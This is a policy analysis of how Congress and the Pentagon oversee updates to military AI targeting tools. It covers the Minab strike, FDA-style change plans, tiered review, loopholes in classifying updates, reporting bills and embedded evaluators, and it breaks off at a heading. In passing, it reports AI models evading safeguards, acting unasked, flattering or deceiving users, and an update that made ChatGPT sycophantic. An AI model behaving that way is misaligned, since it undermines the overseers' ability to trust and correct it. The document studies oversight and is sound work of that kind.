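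Responsibility for Maven is also divided. In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, took over the part of Maven that deals with such images. Pentagon bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their spending on AI, so parts of Maven stayed hidden from the public even after it became permanent. Any briefing to Congress about a change to its models would probably be classified too, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much the committees know.

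The public did learn of one upcoming model change. The Pentagon's March 2026 order to remove Anthropic's products implied that Maven would need a replacement for Claude. People outside the government knew about it because the company and the department were fighting in public. They could not tell from the order which model would replace Claude, when, or how the two compared in tests on real targets.

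### The school strike in Minab

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

AI's role in that strike has not been established. US officials quoted in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

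Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). It is plausible that he did not know, because Anthropic could not see what military users asked the fixed copies of its model.

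None of these accounts blames a recent update. If the main cause was old intelligence, the trouble may have been an update that nobody made, such as a newer photograph or a corrected entry for the building. A better model might have repeated the same error from the same data. But it is also possible that the software ranked the target too highly, or that it displayed the target in a way that discouraged a second look. Investigators would need several records to distinguish these explanations:

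- The target's file, showing when the building entered it, on what evidence, and when someone last checked that evidence.
- The configuration on the day of the strike, including the model, instructions, filters and data sources, preferably with hashes.
- The log of what the system displayed, what its operators asked and what they approved.
- The list of changes in the preceding weeks, with the test results for each.

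The first and third records would show whether AI influenced the decision. The second and fourth would show which version was running and whether it differed from the one testers had examined. The military command, Palantir and the company hosting the model might each hold some of these records, but investigators cannot assume that all of them exist. The early NGC2 prototype kept no log of users' actions, so an investigator could not have reconstructed a decision made on it.

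In September 2026, Democratic senators asked defence officials to investigate AI errors in military operations. Their letter raised the concern that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it effectively, and that faulty operations may have resulted (Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). A letter can draw attention to missing records, but the department does not have to hand them over. A committee can subpoena them, but the Democrats were then in the minority and would have needed Republican support.

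### Why few people raise the alarm

The Minab strike became known around the world, but most errors by a military AI system would be much less visible. The people who might notice them have reasons not to speak up or no way to do so.

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. Sullivan points out that the January AI strategy has classified annexes on "special initiatives", so outsiders do not know everything the Pentagon is trying to accelerate. Sullivan also describes a less deliberate form of concealment. Analysts tend to see what they expect, and their institutions reward reports of success. After an ambiguous strike, it is easier to record that the target was valid than to reopen the question. If an update caused a few more mistakes, such records might not show them, even if nobody lied.

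The people harmed are often foreigners with no representative in Congress and little chance in an American court. Sullivan cites "Test in Ukraine", a programme that lets foreign companies test weapons at the front and get quick reports on how they perform. If a weapon fails, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the harm. Ukraine has good reasons to accept that risk in a war for survival, but a legislator in the company's home country may never hear from the people affected.

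Vendors often know the technology best, but may not be able to see how the military uses it. Those that can may fear losing business if they speak up. At a meeting with industry on 30 January 2026 (U.S. Army, *Army leaders encourage industry to 'bring your core strength'*), Obadal warned companies against taking complaints about NGC2 to Congress. He said such "negativity" was "a non-starter". He wanted them to bring their concerns to the Army instead, arguing that mixed messages create doubt among lawmakers and slow the delivery of equipment.

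"Fire alarm" oversight depends on complaints from people with a stake in the outcome. A rival engineer who wants the contract may be the only outsider able to recognise that an update has broken something. Obadal has a point about motives, since a company that lost a competition has every reason to exaggerate the winner's faults, and a committee may not have the expertise to judge. But Congress can allow for self-interest once it has heard a complaint and asked the Army to respond. If companies complain only to the Army, the office responsible for a fault also decides whether Congress hears about it.

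Department officials face a similar restriction. In October 2025, Hegseth and Feinberg required all Pentagon personnel to coordinate contacts with Congress through a central office. This may prevent contradictory answers, but it also makes it more likely that a tester with doubts about a new version will have to explain them to the department's leadership before telling a congressional committee.

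### When Congress did get results

Despite these obstacles, Congress has obtained information and changed programmes without needing to understand the software in detail. It made half of NGC2's funding depend on a report, and it required notice of waivers for autonomous weapons. GAO's audit, which followed a provision in a Senate report, prompted the Army to prepare the schedule it had lacked.

These interventions all concerned an entire programme or a formal exception to a policy. Congress can withhold money from NGC2 because NGC2 appears in the budget. It would struggle to withhold money from a single version of one application, which has no price of its own and may last six weeks. Withholding money is also a blunt response to a faulty update, because it can delay the repair.

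The Army's augmented-reality headset is the closest example of outsiders learning how a particular version performed. A congressman made public the physical impairments it caused soldiers, who knew something was wrong because they could feel it. If a targeting aid began to mistake more lorries for tanks after an update, its operators might not notice, and any complaint would have to start with someone who had compared the two versions.

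## Matching the review to the size of the change

Congress can withhold money from a whole programme, but neither its members nor the Pentagon's testers can examine every new version of the software in depth. If the testers tried, they would spend most of their time on updates that don't change how a tool behaves. Several writers therefore propose sorting updates by risk and deciding in advance how to respond to each kind. A security patch might need a few hours of automated tests, while a new base model would need both trials with soldiers and a senior civilian's approval. The United States already regulates medical AI in a similar way. The Pentagon's published rules contain parts of such a scheme, but they lack a common definition of a material change, an update large enough to require a new review.

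### The parts of the scheme

The scheme starts with a version register, a list of every version in service. In *Transforming in Contact*, Samuel (2026) proposes a central government register of AI models that would record each model's versions, performance, training data and authorised uses. Authorised uses matter because offices may use the same model for very different work. The register should also show where each version runs.

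Each entry would link to an AI bill of materials, a record of what makes up that version. Congress has encouraged the idea. According to Courtney, a statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 defence policy act said that the Pentagon's policies on software bills of materials should also cover AI "where feasible". Courtney's proposed record has seven parts:

1. The model's design, origin, performance and known biases.
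2. The sources, labelling and gaps of its training and test data.
3. Its training history, including settings and intermediate versions.
4. Any models or components from other suppliers, with their licences.
5. The software libraries it needs.
6. The results of simulated attacks on it.
7. The government's rights to use each component.

Courtney designed this record for models that one armed service passes to another, so it describes a model better than it describes a running system. It leaves out standing instructions, filters, live data sources and connected tools. The code change that set off Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 might not have appeared in it. A record for tracking updates needs to include those four items too.

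With complete records, a computer can list the differences between two versions, and a definition of material change can turn that list into a decision. For a tool that suggests targets, an update might count as material if it does any of the following:

- It replaces the base model.
- It adds a type of target, a region, a sensor or a connected tool.
- It weakens a filter, or removes a step at which a person must confirm something.
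- It pushes a test result past a limit that officials set beforehand.

The last condition is meant to catch updates whose descriptions look harmless. It works only if every update, including a patch, goes through automatic regression tests. Each kind of error should have its own limit. Officials might accept a version whose detection rate for missile launchers is one percentage point lower, but reject any version that mistakes more civilian vehicles for targets. Under a single limit on average accuracy, better recognition of launchers could hide worse recognition of ambulances. Officials should also apply each limit to the pessimistic end of the range of statistical uncertainty, because a test may be too small to detect a decline.

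A version that passes would then be released in stages. It might first run beside the old version without showing its suggestions to anyone, then go to one headquarters, and later to the rest. This reduces the number of decisions that a fault can affect, although a week in a quiet sector may reveal little. If something goes wrong, staff return to the old version, so they must keep it in working order. Security patches complicate this rollback, because restoring all of the old software would bring back the vulnerability that the patch fixed. Staff need to be able to restore the old model while keeping the patched code around it.

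Samuel also wants tamper-evident logs of inputs, model versions, outputs and human decisions. If staff discovered a fault, they could then find every target the faulty version had suggested and re-examine those not yet attacked. Without a version number on each suggestion, they would have to recheck every suggestion or guess which ones were affected. Samuel would have reviewers examine a system at fixed intervals, such as 30, 90 and 180 days. Since a version may be out of service before its 90-day review, reviews should be scheduled by system, not by version, and cover every version the system has used.

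### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The closest working model comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain future changes when it approves the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan, which the FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance keeps:

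- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and what results it must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

A manufacturer that follows the plan can release a new version without asking the FDA again. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the training data. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, it must record the failure and leave the change out.

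In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a patient monitor sounds an alarm when someone becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor still detects nearly as many real emergencies. If the retrained model can also predict an emergency before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to market the device for that purpose, because the plan did not include prediction or say how to test it. An improvement can therefore need a review just as a decline can. A tool approved for finding missile launchers might turn out to be able to predict where they will go next, and commanders would be tempted to rely on untested predictions.

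In another example, the plan for software that analyses photographs of skin lesions lets the manufacturer add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. It does not cover a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients to use without a doctor. Plans should contain a limited number of specific changes and keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer that wants to change the plan itself will generally need to apply again.

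The guidance is not binding, but breaking an authorised plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seek to seize it or stop its sale. The agency otherwise relies heavily on the manufacturer, and does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan when it reviews a later application. The guidance also includes no data on how safe devices have remained after such updates, so it is better evidence that a regulator can write workable rules than that the rules prevent harm.

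### What carries over to weapons

Much of the method would work unchanged for military AI. A programme office can list its planned changes, compare each version with two earlier ones, keep test images away from the vendor and withhold a version that fails. The rule on intended use is especially valuable because it would require a new review when a tool moved from finding tanks to finding people, however little the software had changed.

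Secrecy removes public scrutiny, one of the safeguards in medical device regulation. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise a device's planned changes, test methods and performance requirements. Doctors can read these summaries and report a device that does not match them. A similar summary for a targeting tool would reveal to an enemy what the tool recognises poorly. Overseers with security clearances would therefore have to do the checking that doctors, patients and competitors can do for a medical device.

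Enemies adapt, so an update plan written in January cannot list the decoys they will invent in June. It can approve a general type of change, such as retraining the tool to recognise an already approved target under new camouflage, and set the tests for it. If soldiers need the retrained version before the tests can finish, an emergency release could go only to the units facing the new camouflage and expire after 30 days unless the version passes.

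Realistic data is the hardest thing to replace. Hospitals already perform biopsies, which can show whether a skin-lesion program was right, but after an air strike, often nobody can safely inspect what the bomb hit. If the vendor treats the attackers' own reports as correct when retraining the model, the model may repeat their mistakes. Programme offices would need to pay for test images with independently confirmed contents, and accept that these will cover only some wartime conditions.

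The medical system also depends on a regulator that does not buy the devices it approves, whereas the Pentagon would be customer, user and regulator. DOT&E, the operational test office, is the closest to an independent examiner, but it cannot take a tool away from the army using it. The plan therefore needs an approver outside the programme who has the power to keep an update out of service.

### Courtney's tiers and Lugo and Davis's sub-path

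Courtney proposes three tiers of certification, run by a joint board of the armed services:

| Tier | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries, office automation | Automated security scans and performance tests within 72 hours |
| 2 | Intelligence analysis aids, logistics, prediction of engine faults | A 15-day review that builds on another service's certification |
| 3 | Autonomous weapons, targeting, combat systems | A full "assurance case", with no fixed number of days |

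An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular range of conditions. Courtney would have officials update it every year for AI systems in service, and would add automatic monitoring to detect declines between updates.

The tiers would save time by letting one service rely on another's work. But they sort systems by use and ignore the size of an update. Every update to a targeting tool would fall into tier 3, even a patch, while a new base model for an office chatbot could pass in 72 hours. Reviewers should consider the system's use when deciding how much harm to guard against, and the size of the change when deciding how much of the earlier evidence to replace.

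Courtney expects the services to resist, with the Navy's testers especially unlikely to accept a certificate from the Army. To reassure them, Courtney would have the services take turns providing the board's vice-chairs, and would give the services their authority back if the board missed its own deadlines in its first 18 months. That arrangement penalises only slow decisions, so the board could keep its authority by approving everything on time. The proposed chairman, the head of the Chief Digital and AI Office, also has to meet the 30-day target for new models, so DOT&E should have a veto in tier 3. Courtney does not estimate the board's cost.

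Lugo and Davis would change the planning stage instead. The Software Acquisition Pathway now has one branch for applications and another for software embedded in equipment. They propose a third for AI, in which a programme would have to produce several things before development begins:

- An annex on data that covers its origin, the quality of its labels and its versions.
- A support plan that states what will trigger retraining, rollback or a new authorisation.
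- A record linking each version of the data to the resulting model.
- Specific requirements and review points for human oversight.

This would help a programme office that does not know what to ask for and, as Lugo and Davis point out, would otherwise tend to rely on its contractor's approach. It would also settle the triggers before soldiers depended on the tool and the vendor had more bargaining power. But Lugo and Davis do not set the thresholds, so a programme could comply by writing lenient ones. Their triggers and Courtney's deadlines would work well together if someone outside the programme approved both.

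### Getting notice of an update

Officials cannot classify an update that they do not know about. The main civilian rule on this comes from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also known as M-25-22, uses three strengths of instruction:

| Contract term | Strength |
|---|---|
| The agency can test the system regularly, using data that the vendor cannot see | Required |
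| A new version must meet performance standards before release, or the vendor must restore the old one | Encouraged |
| The vendor gives notice before adding new AI features or components | Agencies "should consider" it "where relevant" |

The weakest instruction therefore applies to the information an agency needs first. The memo suggests testing every three or six months. An agency that followed this exactly could have excellent test data and still not know that the vendor had replaced the model twice since the last test.

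The memo also does not apply to AI acquired as a component of a "national security system". Federal law defines these systems to include those used for intelligence, command and control, and weapons, but not those for routine administrative uses such as payroll. The memo may therefore cover a Pentagon office chatbot on an unclassified network, but it almost certainly exempts a tool that suggests targets. It also exempts the intelligence agencies and most purchases of AI for research. It is unclear whether the memo covers OTAs, because it applies to "any contract" and the law treats OTAs as something other than contracts.

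The exemption weakens one of Lugo and Davis's findings. They rated the Pentagon's guidance for monitoring and updating their imaginary targeting aid as explicit, largely because of this memo. If the aid is a national security system, the memo does not bind its programme office, and the guidance that still applies is less explicit than their rating suggests.

Pentagon negotiators can copy the memo's terms, and under an OTA they can also strengthen them. The notice period for an update should be at least as long as the review that update needs. A uniform 30-day period would delay urgent patches but leave too little time to test a new base model. The contract could also define "material change," a term that President Trump's June 2026 memorandum leaves undefined.

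### Four updates to one tool

Suppose a headquarters has a tool that examines drone and satellite images and suggests targets, and an officer decides which to pursue. Testers have approved one version, and a plan covers later changes. The table shows how four updates might go through the scheme. The 72-hour and 15-day limits come from Courtney's first two tiers, and the rest of the scheme is illustrative.

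| Update | Tests | Who approves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Security scan and automatic regression test | The security official, if all results stay within the limits | 72 hours |
| New filter that withholds suggestions near hospitals and schools | Regression test, cases that the filter must block or let through, and a short trial with operators | The programme manager and a military lawyer | 15 days |
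| Retraining on local imagery | Government images from the region, the original test set and a small operational test | A test official outside the programme, after legal advice | 30 days |
| New base model | All of the above, simulated attacks, a full operational test and a new legal review | A named civilian outside the programme, with DOT&E's agreement | 90 days |

The patch should leave the tool's suggestions unchanged. Testers run the old and new versions on the same stored images, and if the suggestions differ by more than the tool's normal variation, the patch no longer qualifies for fast-track review. If attackers are already exploiting the security flaw, staff install the patch immediately and finish the tests within the 72 hours.

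A filter that only blocks more suggestions could still endanger soldiers by hiding a launcher that is about to fire on them. Operators might also start to assume that anything the filter lets through is far from a hospital, even when the map is out of date. The trial with operators is meant to reveal such habits. A later update that loosened the filter would count as material and go to the civilian who approves new base models.

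An advance plan helps most with retraining. Suppose retraining raises the share of launchers the tool finds in desert images from 84% to 91%, but lowers it in forest images from 90% to 82%. The original test set would reveal the loss. The FDA lets a plan include local versions for particular hospitals, and a military plan could do the same. Headquarters in the desert would get the retrained version, and the register would bar it from use elsewhere.

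The new base model gets the longest review because little of the earlier evidence still applies. The ninety-day review is three times as long as the Pentagon's goal for fielding new models, so the department would have to exempt targeting tools from that goal. The programme can skip newer models that the vendor releases during the review unless they fix a serious fault, but the vendor must keep supplying security patches for the old model in the meantime.

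The plan also has to specify what happens when reviewers miss a deadline. Courtney proposes automatic approval in tier 1, which is reasonable here for a patch that has passed its tests. For the other three updates, the old version should stay in service and the decision should go to the deputy secretary of defense, who can approve the release in writing. This prevents reviewers from blocking an update by ignoring it and creates a signed record of who overrode them.

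Sorting updates by size could save most of the testing time. Suppose, as a rough example, that in a year the tool receives 16 patches that take a tester half a day each, six filter changes that take three days each, three rounds of retraining that take 15 days each and one new base model that takes 60 days. The total is 131 days, compared with 1,560 if all 26 updates got the 60-day review. But 100 such tools would still need about 60 full-time testers, more than DOT&E's civilian staff. The armed services' own testers would have to do most of the testing, with DOT&E checking a sample.

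### How programmes could get around it

A programme could avoid a full review by splitting a large change into small ones. Suppose an office wants the tool to send targets straight to a drone. One update lets the tool write a draft message, another fills in the drone's address, and a third sends the message after ten seconds unless the officer cancels it. Each update looks like a convenience, but together they let the tool send targets without the officer's approval. Classifying every update by its total difference from the last fully reviewed version would close this loophole. Here, the comparison would show a new connected tool and a missing confirmation step, both of which are material.

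Small changes can also interact in ways no one intended. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, although each change in it had looked beneficial in isolation. The plan should therefore require a full review after a set period, such as a year, or after a set number of updates, even if none of them was material.

The programme may also put an update in the wrong category. A manufacturer regulated by the FDA also judges its own changes first, but it risks losing its product if it breaks the plan. A Pentagon programme office has less to fear, and it looks better in the department's monthly figures when it moves fast. Software should therefore classify each update first, by comparing the two bills of materials. The programme could move an update to a stricter category on its own, but would need an outside signature to move it to a looser one.

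Someone also has to check that the bills of materials are accurate. An independent office could re-examine a random sample of the updates that went through as minor. If a programme misclassifies five updates in a year, checking one in ten gives a 41% chance of catching at least one, and checking one in four gives 76%. The penalty could be losing the fast lane for a year, which would matter to an office whose superiors judge it by speed.

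Performance can decline over many updates even if everyone classifies them honestly. Suppose the approved version identifies 95% of vehicles correctly, and the rule allows each update to be up to half a percentage point less accurate than the version before it. Ten updates that each lose half a point would all pass, but together they would lower accuracy to 90% and double the tool's error rate.

The repair is to add a limit against a fixed baseline. If A₀ is the accuracy of the approved version and Aₜ is the accuracy of version *t*, in per cent, each update has to meet two conditions:

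Aₜ ≥ Aₜ₋₁ − 0.5 and Aₜ ≥ A₀ − 1

The first two updates pass, at 94.5% and 94%. The third fails because it would lower accuracy to 93.5%, more than one point below the baseline. The fixed baseline also makes a long decline easier to detect. Testers need about 31,000 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 94.5%, but only about 430 for a fall from 95% to 90%.

A programme could defeat this rule by moving the baseline to each new version, so only a full review should be able to move the baseline. American medical device law has a similar protection. A manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under an approved plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new application.

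The baseline's old test results will become less useful as the enemy's equipment changes. Testers then have to add new images and run the baseline on them, perhaps years after it left service. So if the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the contract has to require the vendor to keep the baseline available.

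## Proposals for reporting and independent scrutiny

Even if a programme office sorts its updates carefully, it may be the only body that knows about a bad one. Several proposals would bring in people from outside the programme. Some would make companies report faults to the Pentagon, one would require evidence before the Pentagon awards a contract, and the most ambitious would put inspectors inside the companies. In the earlier example of a targeting aid whose new model mistakes more lorries for tanks, the proposals differ in who would hear about the fault, how soon, and whether they could do anything about it.

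### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, the secretary of defense would have 180 days to write the reporting rules. Companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, any suspected sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. They would also face three recurring deadlines:

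- At least every 90 days, they must certify that the information they have given is still accurate and complete.
- They must report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it.
- They must report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that it is material.

These deadlines are short by Pentagon standards, but vendors would not have to give notice of every update. A vendor that releases a model every six weeks could replace it twice between certifications. The vendor would report the trouble with lorries only if it knew about it, and it probably would not know if it could not see how soldiers use a fixed copy of its model. The seven-day limit also allows delay, because a company could spend a month deciding whether a fault is material and still have seven days to report it.

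The sponsors stress different dangers. Banks told Vincent that the bill would help the Pentagon "stop insider threats", while Gillibrand spoke of deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The reporting rules suit Banks's concern better, because a company can usually tell that someone has stolen its weights, but there is no obvious point at which it would discover a gradual loss of accuracy.

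The price threshold could also exclude some companies. Each of the four agreements of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million, so the companies that signed them would qualify if the threshold applies to the ceiling, but perhaps not if it applies only to actual spending. A smaller vendor whose model is part of an integrator's product might fall below the threshold either way.

The companies' reports would go to the Pentagon, which can already stop using a model. The bill would give the department better information but little new power, and Congress would benefit only if the department had to pass the reports on. There is also little time to pass the bill, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

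The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026) takes a milder approach to the same security risks. It would have the secretary issue voluntary guidance for companies on vetting staff and controlling access to models. Congress would receive a report by July 2028.

### An earlier bill that would notify Congress

Gillibrand had already introduced a broader bill on 2 June, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. It sets the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines for companies, then gives the secretary seven more days to notify the armed services committees of both houses. If the aid's new model entered service on day 0 and the vendor discovered the fault on day 20, the vendor would have to notify the Pentagon by day 27, and the secretary would have to notify the committees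 by day 34. If the next version arrived on day 42, Congress would have about a week to ask about the faulty model while it was still in use.

The June bill would also be harder to avoid. It covers contracts and any "other agreement", which would include OTAs, and it sets no minimum price. The Pentagon would have to add the reporting clause to existing agreements within 90 days. The seven-day limit starts when a company discovers behaviour "that a reasonable person would deem likely to be material", so the company could not gain time by delaying its own decision about whether the behaviour is material. But the bill covers only models that the secretary designates as "frontier", which leaves the department some control over who has to report.

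Tampering with a model's instructions, filters or update mechanism would count as a reportable incident. A planned update that made the model less accurate would count only if the resulting behaviour posed a "significant risk" to national security or to the department's operations, people or systems. Competent engineers could disagree about whether misidentifying 20 more lorries a week met that standard.

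Companies would report to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also supervises the AI office and its 30-day target for new models. The secretary would forward each report to six named recipients, including the contracting officer, the AI office and US Cyber Command. DOT&E and the inspector general are not on the list, although the secretary may add others. Naming both in the law would be an easy improvement, since DOT&E has testers and the inspector general can demand records.

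The bill's strongest provisions apply before deployment. A tool that recommends targets could not enter operations until an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior had approved it in writing. That official would have to ensure that the department had tested the tool realistically, completed a legal review, set up logs and prepared for a failure. Targeting software used at headquarters would then need a senior review similar to the one already required for autonomous weapons.

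Congress would normally receive notice 15 days before the first deployment of each "category" of such tools. If targeting aids formed one category, the committees could receive a single notice and no further notice of new models for years. The bill's definitions also leave open whether an updated tool needs a new approval. If it does not, officials might catch problems in the first version before anyone used it, but they would learn of problems introduced by later updates only from incident reports.

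### What the fiscal 2027 defence act could add

Congress has passed a defence policy act every year for more than six decades, so the act is the most likely way for any of these ideas to become law. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) discusses this year's bills in the context of a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. According to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), the House and Senate both released versions that day, and differences remained.

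The U.S. House of Representatives' version of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (8 December 2026) has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Another section provides for a register of test facilities and for regional test hubs. The hubs could make realistic trials easier to arrange, but an office would still have to decide whether an update needs one.

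A House subcommittee's draft from May deals with AI faults more directly. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a single programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The law firm Wiley noted in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that the federal government has no comprehensive programme of this kind. The idea is a good one, though negotiators may since have altered or dropped the draft's provisions.

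Incidents would include near misses and any event in which an AI system caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits or became materially less reliable in realistic conditions. For example, an operator could report that the aid had labelled a lorry as a tank, even if the operator corrected the error before anyone fired. If 40 headquarters each saw one such mistake in the fortnight after an update, each might attribute it to chance. An official who received all 40 reports could see the pattern, provided that each report recorded which version of the system was in use.

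The official would sort reports by whether they needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For the last group, staff would have to write a plan to correct the fault, and someone would have to confirm that they had made any fixes in the plan "before continued operational use". This requirement can keep a faulty version out of service, but only if the official decides that the fault needs a department-wide response. The wording also requires proof that staff have made the fixes, which is easier to supply than proof that the fixes work.

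Under the proposed program, soldiers, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected channel. This would help people who now have reason to stay quiet, but the protection is limited. The department could not punish anyone "on the basis of that report alone", and *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* warned that this may offer contractors less security than they hope. The Anthropic dispute suggests why, since an executive's question about a military operation was only one of the Pentagon's stated reasons for distrusting the company, and a rule against punishing a report "alone" might not have helped.

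Congress would receive a yearly report on the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrective action taken. The programme would therefore help the Pentagon soon after an update, but would mostly help Congress review incidents after the fact.

Other sections of the House Armed Services Committee draft could help oversight in some ways and hinder it in others. Section 1513 would make the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons and extend it to AI that influences decisions about the use of force, which would cover headquarters targeting tools. The new policy would have to provide for "rapid revalidation". If that meant repeating the tests after each material change, testers could find the lorry problem before anyone used the new model. But section 1512 would create a framework for deploying models faster, and section 1511 would let officials pay for software at any stage of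 its life from any of the department's main funds. Flexible funding suits software that never reaches a final version, but it would make it even harder to tell from the budget what has changed.

Congress could also create a board outside the department to investigate failures. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November proposal for such a board. It would be useful for military AI only if its members could see classified logs, and even then it would probably learn of a bad update after it had caused harm.

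### Certification before a contract and oversight after it

In a spring 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require AI systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. The company would record the evidence on a model card, a standard document that describes a model. The card would list the assessments performed, representative training data, known ways the system fails, and suitable uses.

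ARI argues that operators cannot fix a badly designed system by watching it closely. For example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do worse on images of Germany or Russia, and its users would get no warning. A card that disclosed this before the contract was awarded would give Congress and the armed forces the same evidence about where to trust the model. Early disclosure would also give the Pentagon more bargaining power, because a programme already under way gains supporters and users who depend on it.

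ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in the field. This is true of some design choices, such as whether the system keeps a log, but much less true of behaviour, because a vendor can replace the model a month after the award without updating the card. Certification would catch a bad first version before use, but it would miss faults introduced by later updates, such as the lorry problem, unless the company had to issue a new card with new test results for each material change.

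Certification also does not suit prototype OTAs well, because a company could certify its general-purpose model at that stage but not a targeting aid it has not yet built. The better time for a full certificate is when these agreements move from prototype to production.

ARI's other main proposal would be less affected by updates. A person would have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system attacked, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. The rule would apply to every version of the model because it governs the procedure around it. Five seconds may be enough time to stop an obvious mistake, but it is hardly enough to discover that a recent update has made the system worse.

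Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argue for rules and oversight throughout a system's acquisition, training, refinement and deployment. This would address changes after the contract award more directly than a single certificate does, since most updates happen during refinement. They point to autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine, which showed early promise but at the front made errors, were hard to repair and succumbed to fairly basic jamming.

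They also want Congress and the public to know more about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and how well they work. They question whether the Pentagon itself can get enough data from companies to monitor performance, and object that industry leaders are helping shape the testing and oversight of products they profit from. Continuous access to data would let reviewers compare each version with the last. But to review a particular update before it is used, reviewers would also need notice of it and a right to delay it.

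### Evaluators who work inside the company

Reporting depends on someone noticing a fault and writing it down, whereas an evaluator based inside an organisation can look for faults directly. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

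OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The comparison with banks makes both arrangements sound somewhat stronger than they are. Bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its practices, while these evaluators are there by agreement and can influence a company mainly by informing people about its practices and embarrassing it.

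The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and in that time a vendor releasing every six weeks would put out about 13 versions.

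These evaluators could discover before release that a new model deceived or flattered its users. They would be poorly placed to find the problem with lorries, because they would not normally see the drone images, instructions and connected tools that turn the model into a targeting aid. A military equivalent would need people with the vendor to learn about coming updates, and people with the programme office or integrator to test what soldiers will use.

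Those people would need security clearances, which can take many months, and permission to see each system. The evaluators at the programme office would also need the government's own test images. Their colleagues at the vendor could have a copy of the new model sent to a government network and tested there, to keep those images away from the company.

Placing six evaluators at each of the eight companies with agreements for classified networks would take 48 people, slightly more than the 45 civilian posts DOT&E had in September 2025, and would cover only the vendors. A smaller team could concentrate on tools that affect the use of force and leave office chatbots to automated tests.

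To be independent, the evaluators should not depend on the vendor, the programme or the AI office for their pay or promotion. DOT&E is the natural office to employ them because it already reports directly to Congress, and the cross-Pentagon assessment team required by section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act could supply common methods. Evaluators should also move between companies every few years so that they don't come to share their hosts' views. Publication can provide less scrutiny here than it does at Anthropic because the Pentagon would classify most of the findings, so evaluators would instead need a right to brief the armed services committees without the department's permission.

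Congress could also let the evaluators hold a material update for, say, ten working days. The deputy secretary could override them in writing and send the committees a copy. The hold would be too short for a full operational test, but long enough to run the old and new models on the same images and find, for example, that the new one misidentified twice as many lorries.

### Delay, secrecy and cost

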